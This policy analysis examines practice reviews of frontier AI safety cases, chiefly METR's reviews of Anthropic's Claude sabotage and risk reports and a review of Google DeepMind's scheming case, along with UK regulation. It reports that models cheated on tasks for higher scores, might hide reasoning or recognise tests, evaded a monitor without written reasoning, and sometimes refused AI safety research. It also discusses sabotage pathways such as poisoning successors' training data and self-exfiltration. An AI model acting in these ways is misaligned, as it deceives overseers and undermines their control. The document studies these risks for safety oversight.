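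A model that does reach this level needs an assessment of the remaining risk, but the framework requires a safety case only at the higher, "critical" levels. Outsiders may therefore never see a successor to this safety case. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply to the review.

### An attempt to reuse the case

Some of the same people later tried to rely on the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Makers of safety-critical products often build on a supplier's safety case for a component, so the team tried to do the same with Google DeepMind's.

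Google DeepMind's argument didn't work for RobotCorp, which wanted to avoid any death and any loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. More importantly, the argument assumes Google's oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind's "inability case" was arguably a control case, because it depended on that oversight. Someone had noticed this confusion on first reading during the original review, but the team never followed it up.

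RobotCorp ended up with an argument based mainly on checking the agent's code and putting physical limits on the robots. The team kept the inability argument as extra support but expects to drop it. The argument's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below one in 10,000. The team split this chance evenly between harm with and without human malice, then split the half without malice evenly between mistakes and scheming, which leaves one in 40,000 for scheming. The team admits that it didn't derive the one in 10,000 from anything, and it had gathered no evidence for the new controls. By the end, it had stopped asking whether to deploy the agent and was asking only whether RobotCorp should fund more work.

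The exercise shares authors with the review, so it isn't independent confirmation. But it does show how demanding the reviewers' standards are, because after 12 weeks, people who knew those standards well still had a case with some of the same gaps they had found in Google DeepMind's.

### What the review cost

The review took about four person-months and covered one round of criticism, with no reply from the developer to assess. An institute with many submissions would struggle to spend that much time on each.

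The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing material the company hadn't supplied, such as the model of the system, the risk scenarios and the criticality assessment. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost at once, and asked for the missing material. But they also think reviewers learn a case better by doing some of this work themselves, and that they should do it before reading the developer's version so that it doesn't shape their ideas.

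The team got least from confirmation theory. The two people who weighed the evidence found that it made them look at the tests from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend the step only if there is time. Their remark about the outputs seems a little harsh, because the distinction between moderate and weak support is one of the clearest results in the review. The team skipped a check on established safety theories because Google DeepMind hadn't cited any.

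Before the structured analysis, each reviewer read the paper alone and wrote down doubts. This step took the least effort and may have yielded the most for the effort involved. Together, the notes already contained many of the later findings, and the reviewers with the most experience of AI and safety engineering spotted the most, so it is hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers credit it with bringing the important concerns to light, but they had studied the method the week before that first reading, and nobody gave the same paper to a team that hadn't.

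## Questioning the developer and reviewing revised drafts

The people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case often had to guess what the company meant, but METR could ask Anthropic. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three documents in which Anthropic argued that a risk from its models was very low. These were not government reviews. Each time, METR sent questions, saw material the public hasn't seen and gave Anthropic its objections before publishing them.

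METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times. It grades its objections by how much they threaten that conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change it. A significant issue casts real doubt on some claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably make METR reject the conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues in the three documents, though it came close to recording one in the last.

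### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's first report argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging something on its own initiative and so contributing to a later catastrophe. Samuel Bowman, one of its authors, said in a talk (*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, 2025) that the work took about six months and meant talking to hundreds of people. The report covers nine ways the harm could begin, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's computers. Three general claims support the conclusion:

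- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Besides the unredacted draft, it saw samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the internal evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 hadn't reached a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

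METR objected mainly to how Anthropic used the second claim. Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives could fool its tests only by working out a strategy, and that Opus 4 couldn't do this without writing down reasoning that staff would notice. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad motive, or recognising a test, might not be complex, and that training could turn either into something like an instinct, with no written reasoning to find. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence.

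METR also thought Anthropic had overstated some of its evidence. For example, Anthropic's auditors had found the faults in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR pointed out that these faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would catch something subtle. The pharmacy made a similar mistake when it tested its filter on errors written by its own staff.

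METR also objected to how Anthropic interpreted its evidence on cheating. During training, Opus 4 sometimes cheated on tasks to get a higher score, and Anthropic trained against the cheating it caught. Mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning then fell at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic found this reassuring because it expected the mentions to fall faster if the model was learning to hide what it did. METR didn't think anyone knew which rate to expect. An honest model and a secretive one could both produce the same pattern, in which case the pattern is hardly evidence.

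### A wrong answer to a simple question

Near the start of the pilot review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several covered things the company might not have thought to mention, such as training that quietly reduces a dangerous ability, or special tools that make the model more capable. Another was the general assumption that Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers.

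One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't rewarded or penalised the model during training for what its written reasoning looked like. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. Anthropic's inferences from clean-looking reasoning would then be much weaker.

Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) admitted in the published version that there had been "internal miscommunications", which became clear only because of METR's questions. It also said that it had moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and that working with METR had sped up some of the changes.

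This is probably the best evidence that questioning a developer is worthwhile. METR could not have found the mistake by reading the draft more carefully, because Anthropic's own staff had misunderstood how they had trained the model. But METR found it only because it chose this answer as one of five topics to follow up. If Anthropic had given another wrong answer in equally good faith, METR might well have accepted it.

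METR also tried to check the answers by asking to interview employees who hadn't seen what their employer had written. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees in private. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, who reported nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. If one in five of the relevant employees knew of a problem (an invented figure), a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, and ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time.

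METR couldn't check some of Anthropic's answers. For example, Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 being similar to earlier models, but METR couldn't verify the company's estimate of how much it had increased computing power.

### What the internal team did

Anthropic also had the pilot report reviewed internally by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its Alignment Stress-Testing team. Bowman says the team had the same information as the report's authors, checked the report's facts and reanalysed many of its results. METR had to work out what to ask for, and Bowman says it took several attempts to settle which files to share and what kind of answers to give.

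Both teams accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not all of its reasoning. Bowman describes the internal team's disagreements as about framing and METR's as about details. The clearest example of a concern that only one team uncovered was the training pressure on the model's reasoning. Anthropic says METR's questions exposed the confusion about this, even though the internal team had better access. Insiders may have shared the mistaken belief, whereas METR didn't know how Anthropic trained its models and so had to ask.

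Where the two teams agreed, they weren't two independent witnesses. METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after it started, so it could have picked up an objection there. Government reviewers in the same position should write down their own objections before opening the company's. (They would also need to do this to estimate how many flaws both teams had missed.)

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and they thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. They published anyway because they didn't want to wait for consensus on difficult questions.

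### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic was making a different argument. The pilot report had started from the model's unreliability on long tasks. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied more on the model's character, and made four general claims:

- Anthropic's standard training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals.
- An extensive assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
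- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
- Limits on its ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans, together with security and monitoring, make it very hard for the model to do anything ambitious and harmful.

METR received the draft on 11 February and asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later.

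METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first major objection was that the assessment might not have been sensitive enough to find bad goals. Much of it used artificial scenarios, which the model may have recognised as tests, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often this happened or whether it changed the model's behaviour. METR also had examples of misbehaviour, some of which the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 attempts and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five, though it warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous. None of the examples was very serious, but METR thought an assessment that missed some of them might also have missed more serious misbehaviour. It recorded its view of the third claim as "uncertain".

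The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do without human help. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR would examine more closely in its next review.

METR had more evidence than a reader of the report would have. In preliminary tests, it had found that Opus 4.5 could sometimes do things without a monitor noticing, even when the model wrote no reasoning at all, and it expected the same of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that secret reasoning should help a model most in subjects like mathematics, and took poor results there as a good sign for other subjects. METR disagreed, because deciding whether to cheat takes much less reasoning than solving a hard problem. A model that kept this decision out of its written reasoning could earn higher scores in training without alerting anyone.

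Some of Anthropic's answers settled an objection without changing the report. For instance, Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first called the lack of information about the scan a significant issue. Anthropic then told it privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, and that it had run additional scans. METR downgraded the issue to minor. When private answers like these lead METR to drop an objection, it marks the objection "resolved by private correspondence" so that readers know part of the argument isn't in the report.

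A developer's private answers can also make a reviewer more suspicious. When METR heard that faulty experiments had probably overstated the model's skill at covert sabotage, it worried slightly less about that skill but became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Why METR published two reviews

METR published one review of the February draft and another of the March revision. METR (2026) recommends reading the first, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

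For example, one of the removed objections concerned how a model might acquire dangerous goals. In the February draft, Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce such goals, but it mainly considered reinforcement learning. METR replied that a model could also pick them up earlier, while learning from text or imitating examples. It called this a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's claim. After the revision, METR dropped the objection, upgraded its rating of the analysis to "sufficient" and changed "mostly agree" to "agree".

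Somebody who saw only the new ratings would think that Anthropic had made a sound argument from the start and that METR had nothing to add. To prevent this, METR includes an appendix in each version that lists the objections it removed. Without that record, nobody could use the review to judge either party's work, or tell whether the reviewers had helped a great deal or barely read the draft.

For the pilot report, METR published only its final review. In it, METR says that an earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues and the final one 9 and 3, but doesn't list the ones that disappeared. Subtraction doesn't show how many there were, because some issues in the final version were new. The table counts the objections that METR still held before and after each revision, leaving out those it dropped completely after private correspondence.

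| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant issues before revision | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Significant issues after revision | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Minor issues before revision | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| Minor issues after revision | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Did METR publish a review of the original? | No | Yes | Yes |

The numbers don't measure how much safer anything became. A developer can remove an objection by gathering better evidence, explaining its reasoning or making a more modest claim. Most of the objections that disappeared from the Opus 4.6 review were about unclear or missing reasoning, which a company can fix in six days. Most of the significant objections that remained would have needed new experiments, such as training a model to hide its reasoning to see how good it could get.

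METR asked for one easy fix that Anthropic apparently didn't make. It wanted Anthropic to state in the report that the conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The pilot report had included this condition, and METR was still asking for it in March.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's third review covered one section of the company-wide risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any of the company's weaker models was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It focused on AI research, which it understood best and treated as an early warning for other fields. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer showed its limits, so the company relied mainly on the survey.

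The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Of 16 employees, three initially thought this likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with this evidence:

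- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. This can correct mistakes in one direction but not in the other, and employees may feel some pressure to give the reassuring answer in a conversation.
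- The survey's opening told employees that the company would use it to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- METR's own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

METR's broader objection was that even if AI can't do all of the research, it could speed up progress dramatically by doing all the engineering and running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Ruling out full automation therefore isn't enough to rule out the danger. METR also wanted an argument, ideally with evidence, that AI research would give early warning for fields such as biology.

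Questioning exposed another factual mistake. Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so 15 people had said "unlikely", not 16. METR (2026) called this a significant issue with its original review of the Opus 4.6 report. In that review, in March, METR had criticised the follow-up but accepted that all five had changed their answers.

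METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. It based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report. It says it would have asked for much more information and, if the answers weren't good enough, called some of the issues critical.

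This exposes a weakness in METR's grading system. An issue counts as critical only if it makes METR reject the conclusion, so an inadequate report can have no critical issues if outside evidence supports its conclusion. METR explains this clearly in its text, but someone who skims the tables will see "agree" next to the main conclusion. A reviewer of safety cases should grade the argument on the developer's evidence alone and say separately whether the conclusion seems true.

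METR finished the second version of this review in April, before Anthropic had revised the report, so it reviewed the changes it expected the company to make. It removed its objection to the miscount because it expected Anthropic to correct the error, and promised another review if the published text differed in a way that mattered. Readers of that version are taking a promise partly on trust, so it would have been safer to wait for the new text.

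### Helping and judging

A reviewer who suggests improvements may later have to judge them. Suppose the pharmacy's reviewers advise it to test the filter on 300 real mistakes, and the company does. The reviewers will be pleased that it followed their advice, and they may not ask whether all 300 mistakes came from the same week or whether 100 of them are the same mistake in slightly different words.

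METR was in this position almost from the start. A few of its staff had commented informally on drafts of the pilot report before the official review began. In its reviews, METR also recommends changes to Anthropic's practices, not just to the text of its reports. In March 2026, for example, it advised Anthropic to extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If Anthropic follows this advice and cites the monitoring in a future report, METR will have to judge evidence that it asked for.

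Reviewers would give up too much if they refused to help developers in order to stay independent. Without help, Anthropic might have kept making the same mistake about its training, and surely the worst outcome of a practice review is that everyone stays independent and the model is less safe. It would be better for reviewers to finish grading the first draft before giving any advice, as METR nearly does with its two-version system. An institute with enough staff could also have different people assess the revision.

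The developer also decides what the argument is about. METR distinguishes this kind of review, in which it criticises a developer's case, from an assessment in which it makes its own case for how large the risk is. It attempted such an assessment in its report on the AI agents that four companies use internally. Reviewers of a developer's argument can check whether its nine pathways are covered properly and suggest a tenth, but they start from the company's list. People who build their own assessment may think of different dangers, but they need much more time and access, and their argument is also unchecked until someone else reviews it.

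### What a government reviewer could copy

AISI could use the checklist, the follow-up questions and the two published versions without any legal powers if the developer agreed. Its own evidence would help it ask better questions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company while AISI's testers watch for sabotage of safety research.

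Some of AISI's findings have already become part of a developer's argument. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said the model was less likely than earlier ones to refuse to help with AI safety research, a problem that had been especially common in AISI's tests. METR asked why the model had improved, and dropped its objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. AISI could have rerun its tests, but it would then be reviewing a case that used its own results, so someone else should check that part.

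AISI may also be able to examine claims that METR couldn't fully assess. METR didn't investigate in depth whether AI research gives early warning of dangerous automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as cyber security and biological weapons, both of which AISI covers in its model testing.

METR's dependence on Anthropic's good faith is harder to fix. METR has acknowledged that it had to take many of the company's statements on trust and that its process wouldn't withstand a developer determined to game it. A government reviewer without legal powers would have the same problem. It might get less candid answers than METR did if the company thought the same officials would regulate it in a few years. A mandate with penalties for false statements would make lying riskier, but it wouldn't have prevented the mistaken claim about training, which Anthropic's staff seem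 to have believed.

Voluntary review can also stop. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the company's risk reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

METR's reviews differ from a regulator's mostly in timing. METR finished all three after the models were already in public use, and in both of the 2026 reviews it counted the lack of serious incidents as evidence. A regulator that has to decide before a release won't have that evidence. On the automated research section, a regulator would probably have had to reject an argument whose conclusion METR accepted. Reviewers who want practice for such decisions should commit to a verdict on the developer's draft before they look at anything that happened after the launch.

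## Reaching a decision that has no legal force

METR could tell Anthropic that its survey of 16 employees was poor evidence and still agree that the risk was very low. A regulator given the same survey would have to decide whether the company could go ahead.

A practice review ends with a private letter, a published opinion or comments on a draft, and the developer can ignore any of them. Where the law requires approval, a regulator can accept the safety case, accept it with conditions, demand more evidence or refuse it.

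### One survey before two reviewers

Anthropic used the survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR publicly criticised the survey's vague answer options, one-sided follow-up and one missing reply, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Nobody had to rerun the survey, and Opus 4.6 stayed on sale.

Now suppose that a regulator had received the same argument before the launch. Its options would look something like this:

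- Accept: officials write down why 15 answers of "unlikely" are enough. They can't point to the model's record in public use, as METR did, because the public hasn't used it yet.
- Accept with conditions: Anthropic may launch, but within 60 days it must ask all 16 people for a percentage, with an outsider running the follow-up. The regulator needs staff to check the new answers and a power to withdraw its approval if they are bad.
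- Demand more: Anthropic must hand over the original answers and any notes of the follow-up conversations. The launch waits in the meantime.
- Refuse: Anthropic appeals, and its lawyers point out that METR's own tests supported the company's conclusion.

Refusal is the hardest of these to defend, because the regulator would be rejecting a bad argument for something that is probably true. The result of an appeal might depend on the wording of the law. A bad survey is a good reason to refuse if the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, but the regulator would probably lose if it had to show that the model is dangerous. METR didn't have to choose between these standards, and it reported both its low opinion of the evidence and its agreement with the conclusion.

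Demanding more looks like the best choice here, since asking 16 people for a number takes about a day.

### Advice and orders

In June 2026, the House of Lords briefly discussed what may be a real example of a developer overruling its reviewers. According to the Hansard record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch. The peer said that some of these weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models early but didn't address the rest of the claim.

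Anthropic may have had a good answer. Testers find weaknesses in nearly every set of safeguards, and the company may have fixed the worst ones or judged the others too difficult for most people to exploit. But nobody in Britain could make it answer. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent launches, and the minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks.

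In the same exchange, another peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the two models from everyone who wasn't a US citizen. A third understood that American officials had used existing legislation to act on security flaws. The minister said that the models had become unavailable worldwide. The American order was more effective than advice, but it is a poor example for a regulator of safety cases, because nobody can weigh a long technical argument in 90 minutes.

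### What reviewers don't have to practise

A deadline limits how much a regulator can examine. METR could ask Anthropic about more than two dozen points in the Opus 4.6 report because the model was already on sale and nobody was waiting for its verdict. An official with a month left would have to choose the five or six most important ones.

A regulator can also compel a company to answer, but AISI has had trouble getting companies to do so almost from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee found that AISI couldn't get access to some developers' models before release, and called on the next government to identify any companies that had refused. Publicity was about the only penalty available then, and again when Anthropic kept a model from AISI in September 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November that voluntary cooperation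 doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ", as they do at the end of any practice review that goes badly.

A regulator can also penalize a company for leaving things out. Suppose the pharmacy's staff knew that their filter missed doses written in words and didn't mention it. Practice reviewers who find out a year later will trust the company less, but a regulator may fine it, so a manager who has to sign the safety case has a reason to ask the staff what they know. The threat of a fine can't do much about mistakes that everyone at the company believes, but it should reduce how often people leave out problems they know about.

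Because companies can appeal, a regulator has to explain its decisions more carefully than a practice reviewer, who can just write "we weren't convinced by the filter evidence." The regulator has to identify the claim that failed, say what evidence would have been enough, and apply the same standard to the next company. If it refused the pharmacy for testing only 30 real mistakes after accepting 30 from an insurer, the pharmacy's lawyers would point this out. A practice reviewer could make the same inconsistent decisions and might never notice.

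A wrong refusal also has a cost, which practice reviewers don't pay. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the pharmacy's chatbot is dangerous. Put the harm from approving a dangerous chatbot at 100 and the loss from refusing a safe one at 10. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected costs are:

- accept: 5% × 100 = 5;
- refuse: 95% × 10 = 9.5.

Accepting is better. In general, if p is the chance of danger, L the harm from a wrong acceptance and C the cost of a wrong refusal, the regulator should prefer accepting to refusing when

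p < C / (C + L)

which here is about 9%.

But the regulator could also demand another test. Suppose the test would catch a dangerous chatbot 80% of the time, would never fail a safe one, and would delay the launch, causing a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 1 + 5% × 20% × 100 = 2, so the regulator should ask for the test rather than choose either alternative. If the delay caused a loss of 5 instead, the total would be 6, and the regulator should accept the case as it stands.

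Delay has no consequences in a practice review, so asking for more evidence nearly always looks right. Reviewers trained this way may become regulators who keep asking for evidence when they should decide. One simple exercise would be to write next to each request how many days of delay it would be worth. I suspect many would be worth less than a week.

### Candour and effort

Developers might be franker when nothing they admit can lead to a fine. Consistent with this, Anthropic told METR in private about faulty experiments, and admitted in print that internal miscommunication had led it to give a wrong answer about training. But nobody has published a comparison of what a company told a voluntary reviewer and what it told a regulator about the same model, so the idea that Anthropic would have said less to a regulator is a guess.

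OpenAI comes closest to providing a comparison, because it keeps one document for legal compliance and another for its own purposes. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. Its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further, and is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks. A reviewer who had practised on the voluntary document might therefore be disappointed by the compulsory one. However, a company can be ambitious in a voluntary document partly because breaking a promise in it has milder consequences.

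The opposite worry is that companies won't put much work into a document that can't stop a launch. The survey of 16 people supports this view, but Anthropic's pilot sabotage report doesn't, since the company spent months on it when no law required it. Both documents came from Anthropic, so the absence of a law can't fully explain the difference in effort. Companies that have volunteered nothing might well behave differently, but there is no evidence about their safety cases.

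### Goodwill

Reviewers without legal power may be bolder, because a harsh opinion won't block a product launch and can't be overturned on appeal. They may also soften their findings because they want the company to invite them back.

The harshest detailed review on record, of Google DeepMind's scheming case, came from people who had no access to lose. METR, which depended on Anthropic for access, agreed with the company's main conclusion three times. This contrast is weak evidence that dependence makes reviewers gentler, because Anthropic's arguments may have been better or private evidence may have reassured METR. METR also published facts that embarrassed the company.

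Softening would also be hard to detect. Grading an objection "minor" when it should be "significant" looks like any other judgement, and the reviewer may not know why they chose the lower grade.

The British government values its good relations with developers. In June, a peer asked whether ministers had found out if Anthropic was fixing a weakness in Fable's safeguards. According to Hansard, the minister spoke of AISI's "great relationships with frontier developers" and said that AISI publishes its findings so that others can address the risks. Nothing in that answer suggests that AISI has toned down a finding, but AISI has an obvious reason to protect relationships that the minister described as its focus.

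A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, even if AISI never gained the power to refuse anything. The Commons committee lists access and the power to halt a deployment as separate gaps, so Parliament could fill one without the other. Reviewers who were sure of seeing the next model could afford to be rude about this one. (Regulators can also grow too fond of the companies they regulate, so legal power isn't a complete cure.)

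### British law in December 2026

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year contained a similar commitment. The government hasn't introduced such a law, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they hadn't used these powers by mid-October.

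Ministers declined to commit themselves for most of 2026. In a September letter, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the chair of the Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no examples (Narayan, 2026). Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had also declined to back a bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower measures on national security. A few weeks later, Narayan said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

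Narayan argued in part that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated the position (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but this is not a ban on training. Copyright law also gives nobody a reason to ask whether a model is safe.

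Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said officials told the committee in October that the government hadn't decided how or when it would act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Several of the ten gaps that it wants the government to fill would matter to a reviewer of safety cases:

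- AISI has no statutory right of access to models.
- Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
- The government can't restrict or halt a deployment.
- The law doesn't define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

The last gap may be the most important, because a regulator can't apply a standard that doesn't exist. The pharmacy, for example, chose its own standard. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

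The committee doesn't think any single law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It wants a government strategy explaining how the old and new laws would fit together. It also points out that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British duty to submit a safety case would therefore probably have to apply to companies that offer a model in Britain, wherever they trained it.

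In the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and have the power to enforce the law.

The government doesn't appear to have replied formally to *Guardrails for growth* by early December, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, responded to some of its themes on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in front of a committee of senior MPs. Burnham proposed four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should be a force for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the experts might work inside the labs. Byrne then asked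 whether the labs would go along with this, given how much evidence Anthropic had recently cut from an evaluator's report. Burnham said the principles had come partly from talks with the labs, including Anthropic, and called them the start of a conversation.

Outside checks remain voluntary for now. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Burnham "has asked" companies to be transparent and is offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government also promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and some of their suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the government describes it, the bill wouldn't require developers to show that their models are safe.

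AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could help practice reviewers a lot, because reviewers and developers often disagree about what a safety case should contain. AISI could first test a draft standard on a few volunteered cases to see whether two reviewers who apply it reach the same verdict.

Nobody yet knows whether a British regulator would review safety cases from AI developers or from the businesses that use their systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, Narayan (2026) said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ...". Under that approach, the pharmacy chain might have to write the safety case, with whatever information its AI supplier was willing to share. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*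 (2026) that powerful developers already pass too much liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often worse placed to spot the risks. AISI has mostly worked with developers. If the duty fell on business users, its staff would have practised on the wrong kind of safety case, and the attempt to reuse Google DeepMind's case for an invented robot company suggests that users' cases are difficult.

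### What the EU and California already require

Some developers already have to write documents that resemble parts of a safety case. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. OpenAI uses its governance framework for both laws.

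OpenAI says in the framework that it documents why each model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop being valid. This is close to a safety case with an expiry clause. Google DeepMind's case on Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such clause apart from a four-month time limit.

A reviewer could learn a lot from these justifications. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, and it treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk but doesn't say how large, so a reviewer would first look for the margin it used. The framework also describes most of the company's risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, so a reviewer would have to ask how much the decision had relied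 on them.

No European or Californian authority appears to have published a critique of any of these justifications. Officials may be reviewing them in private, in which case they are gaining the experience that AISI lacks. However, they may mainly be checking whether each company followed its own framework, which is much easier to determine but does not show whether the framework itself is weak.

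### The nuclear precedent

British nuclear regulators have run a voluntary review, the Generic Design Assessment, since 2007. A reactor company asks them to examine its design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. Even after a favourable result, whoever wants to build the reactor still needs a licence.

The review gave the regulators practice at finding faults while a company could still fix them. In 2009 they objected that the EPR, a French design, didn't sufficiently separate the computers that run the reactor from those that make it safe in an emergency. EDF and Areva, the companies behind the design, agreed to add a backup that doesn't use computers. The regulators also practised conditional acceptance. They gave the EPR interim approval in December 2011 with 31 issues outstanding, and full approval a year later, once the companies had resolved them.

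Another reactor, the American AP1000, received interim approval on the same day, with 51 issues outstanding. The review had no deadline, so Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, was able to pause the work until it had a prospective British customer. The review didn't finish until 2017.

Later, in 2015, the French regulator announced that parts of the EPR reactor vessel at Flamanville, in Normandy, contained steel with too much carbon. British reviewers could not have found this even by reading the design perfectly, because the fault was in how a supplier had made the steel. Reviewers of AI safety cases have a similar problem when a developer describes how it meant to train a model but the actual training was different.

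The comparison with AISI has an important limit, because the nuclear reviewers already had the power to refuse a licence later. A reactor company that ignored their objections was only postponing the need to answer them, but a developer that ignores AISI's objections may never have to.

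## Measuring what reviewers have learned

A review produces a list of objections, but nobody knows how many it missed. The team that examined Google DeepMind's scheming case recorded 20 defeaters, which would be nearly all of them if the case contained 22 but only a third if it contained 60.

An institute that wants to know whether its reviewers are improving has to estimate their detection rate, the share of decisive flaws they find in a set of cases. It also has to know how often they object to things that are fine, because a reviewer who objects to every sentence will have a perfect detection rate.

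### Planting flaws

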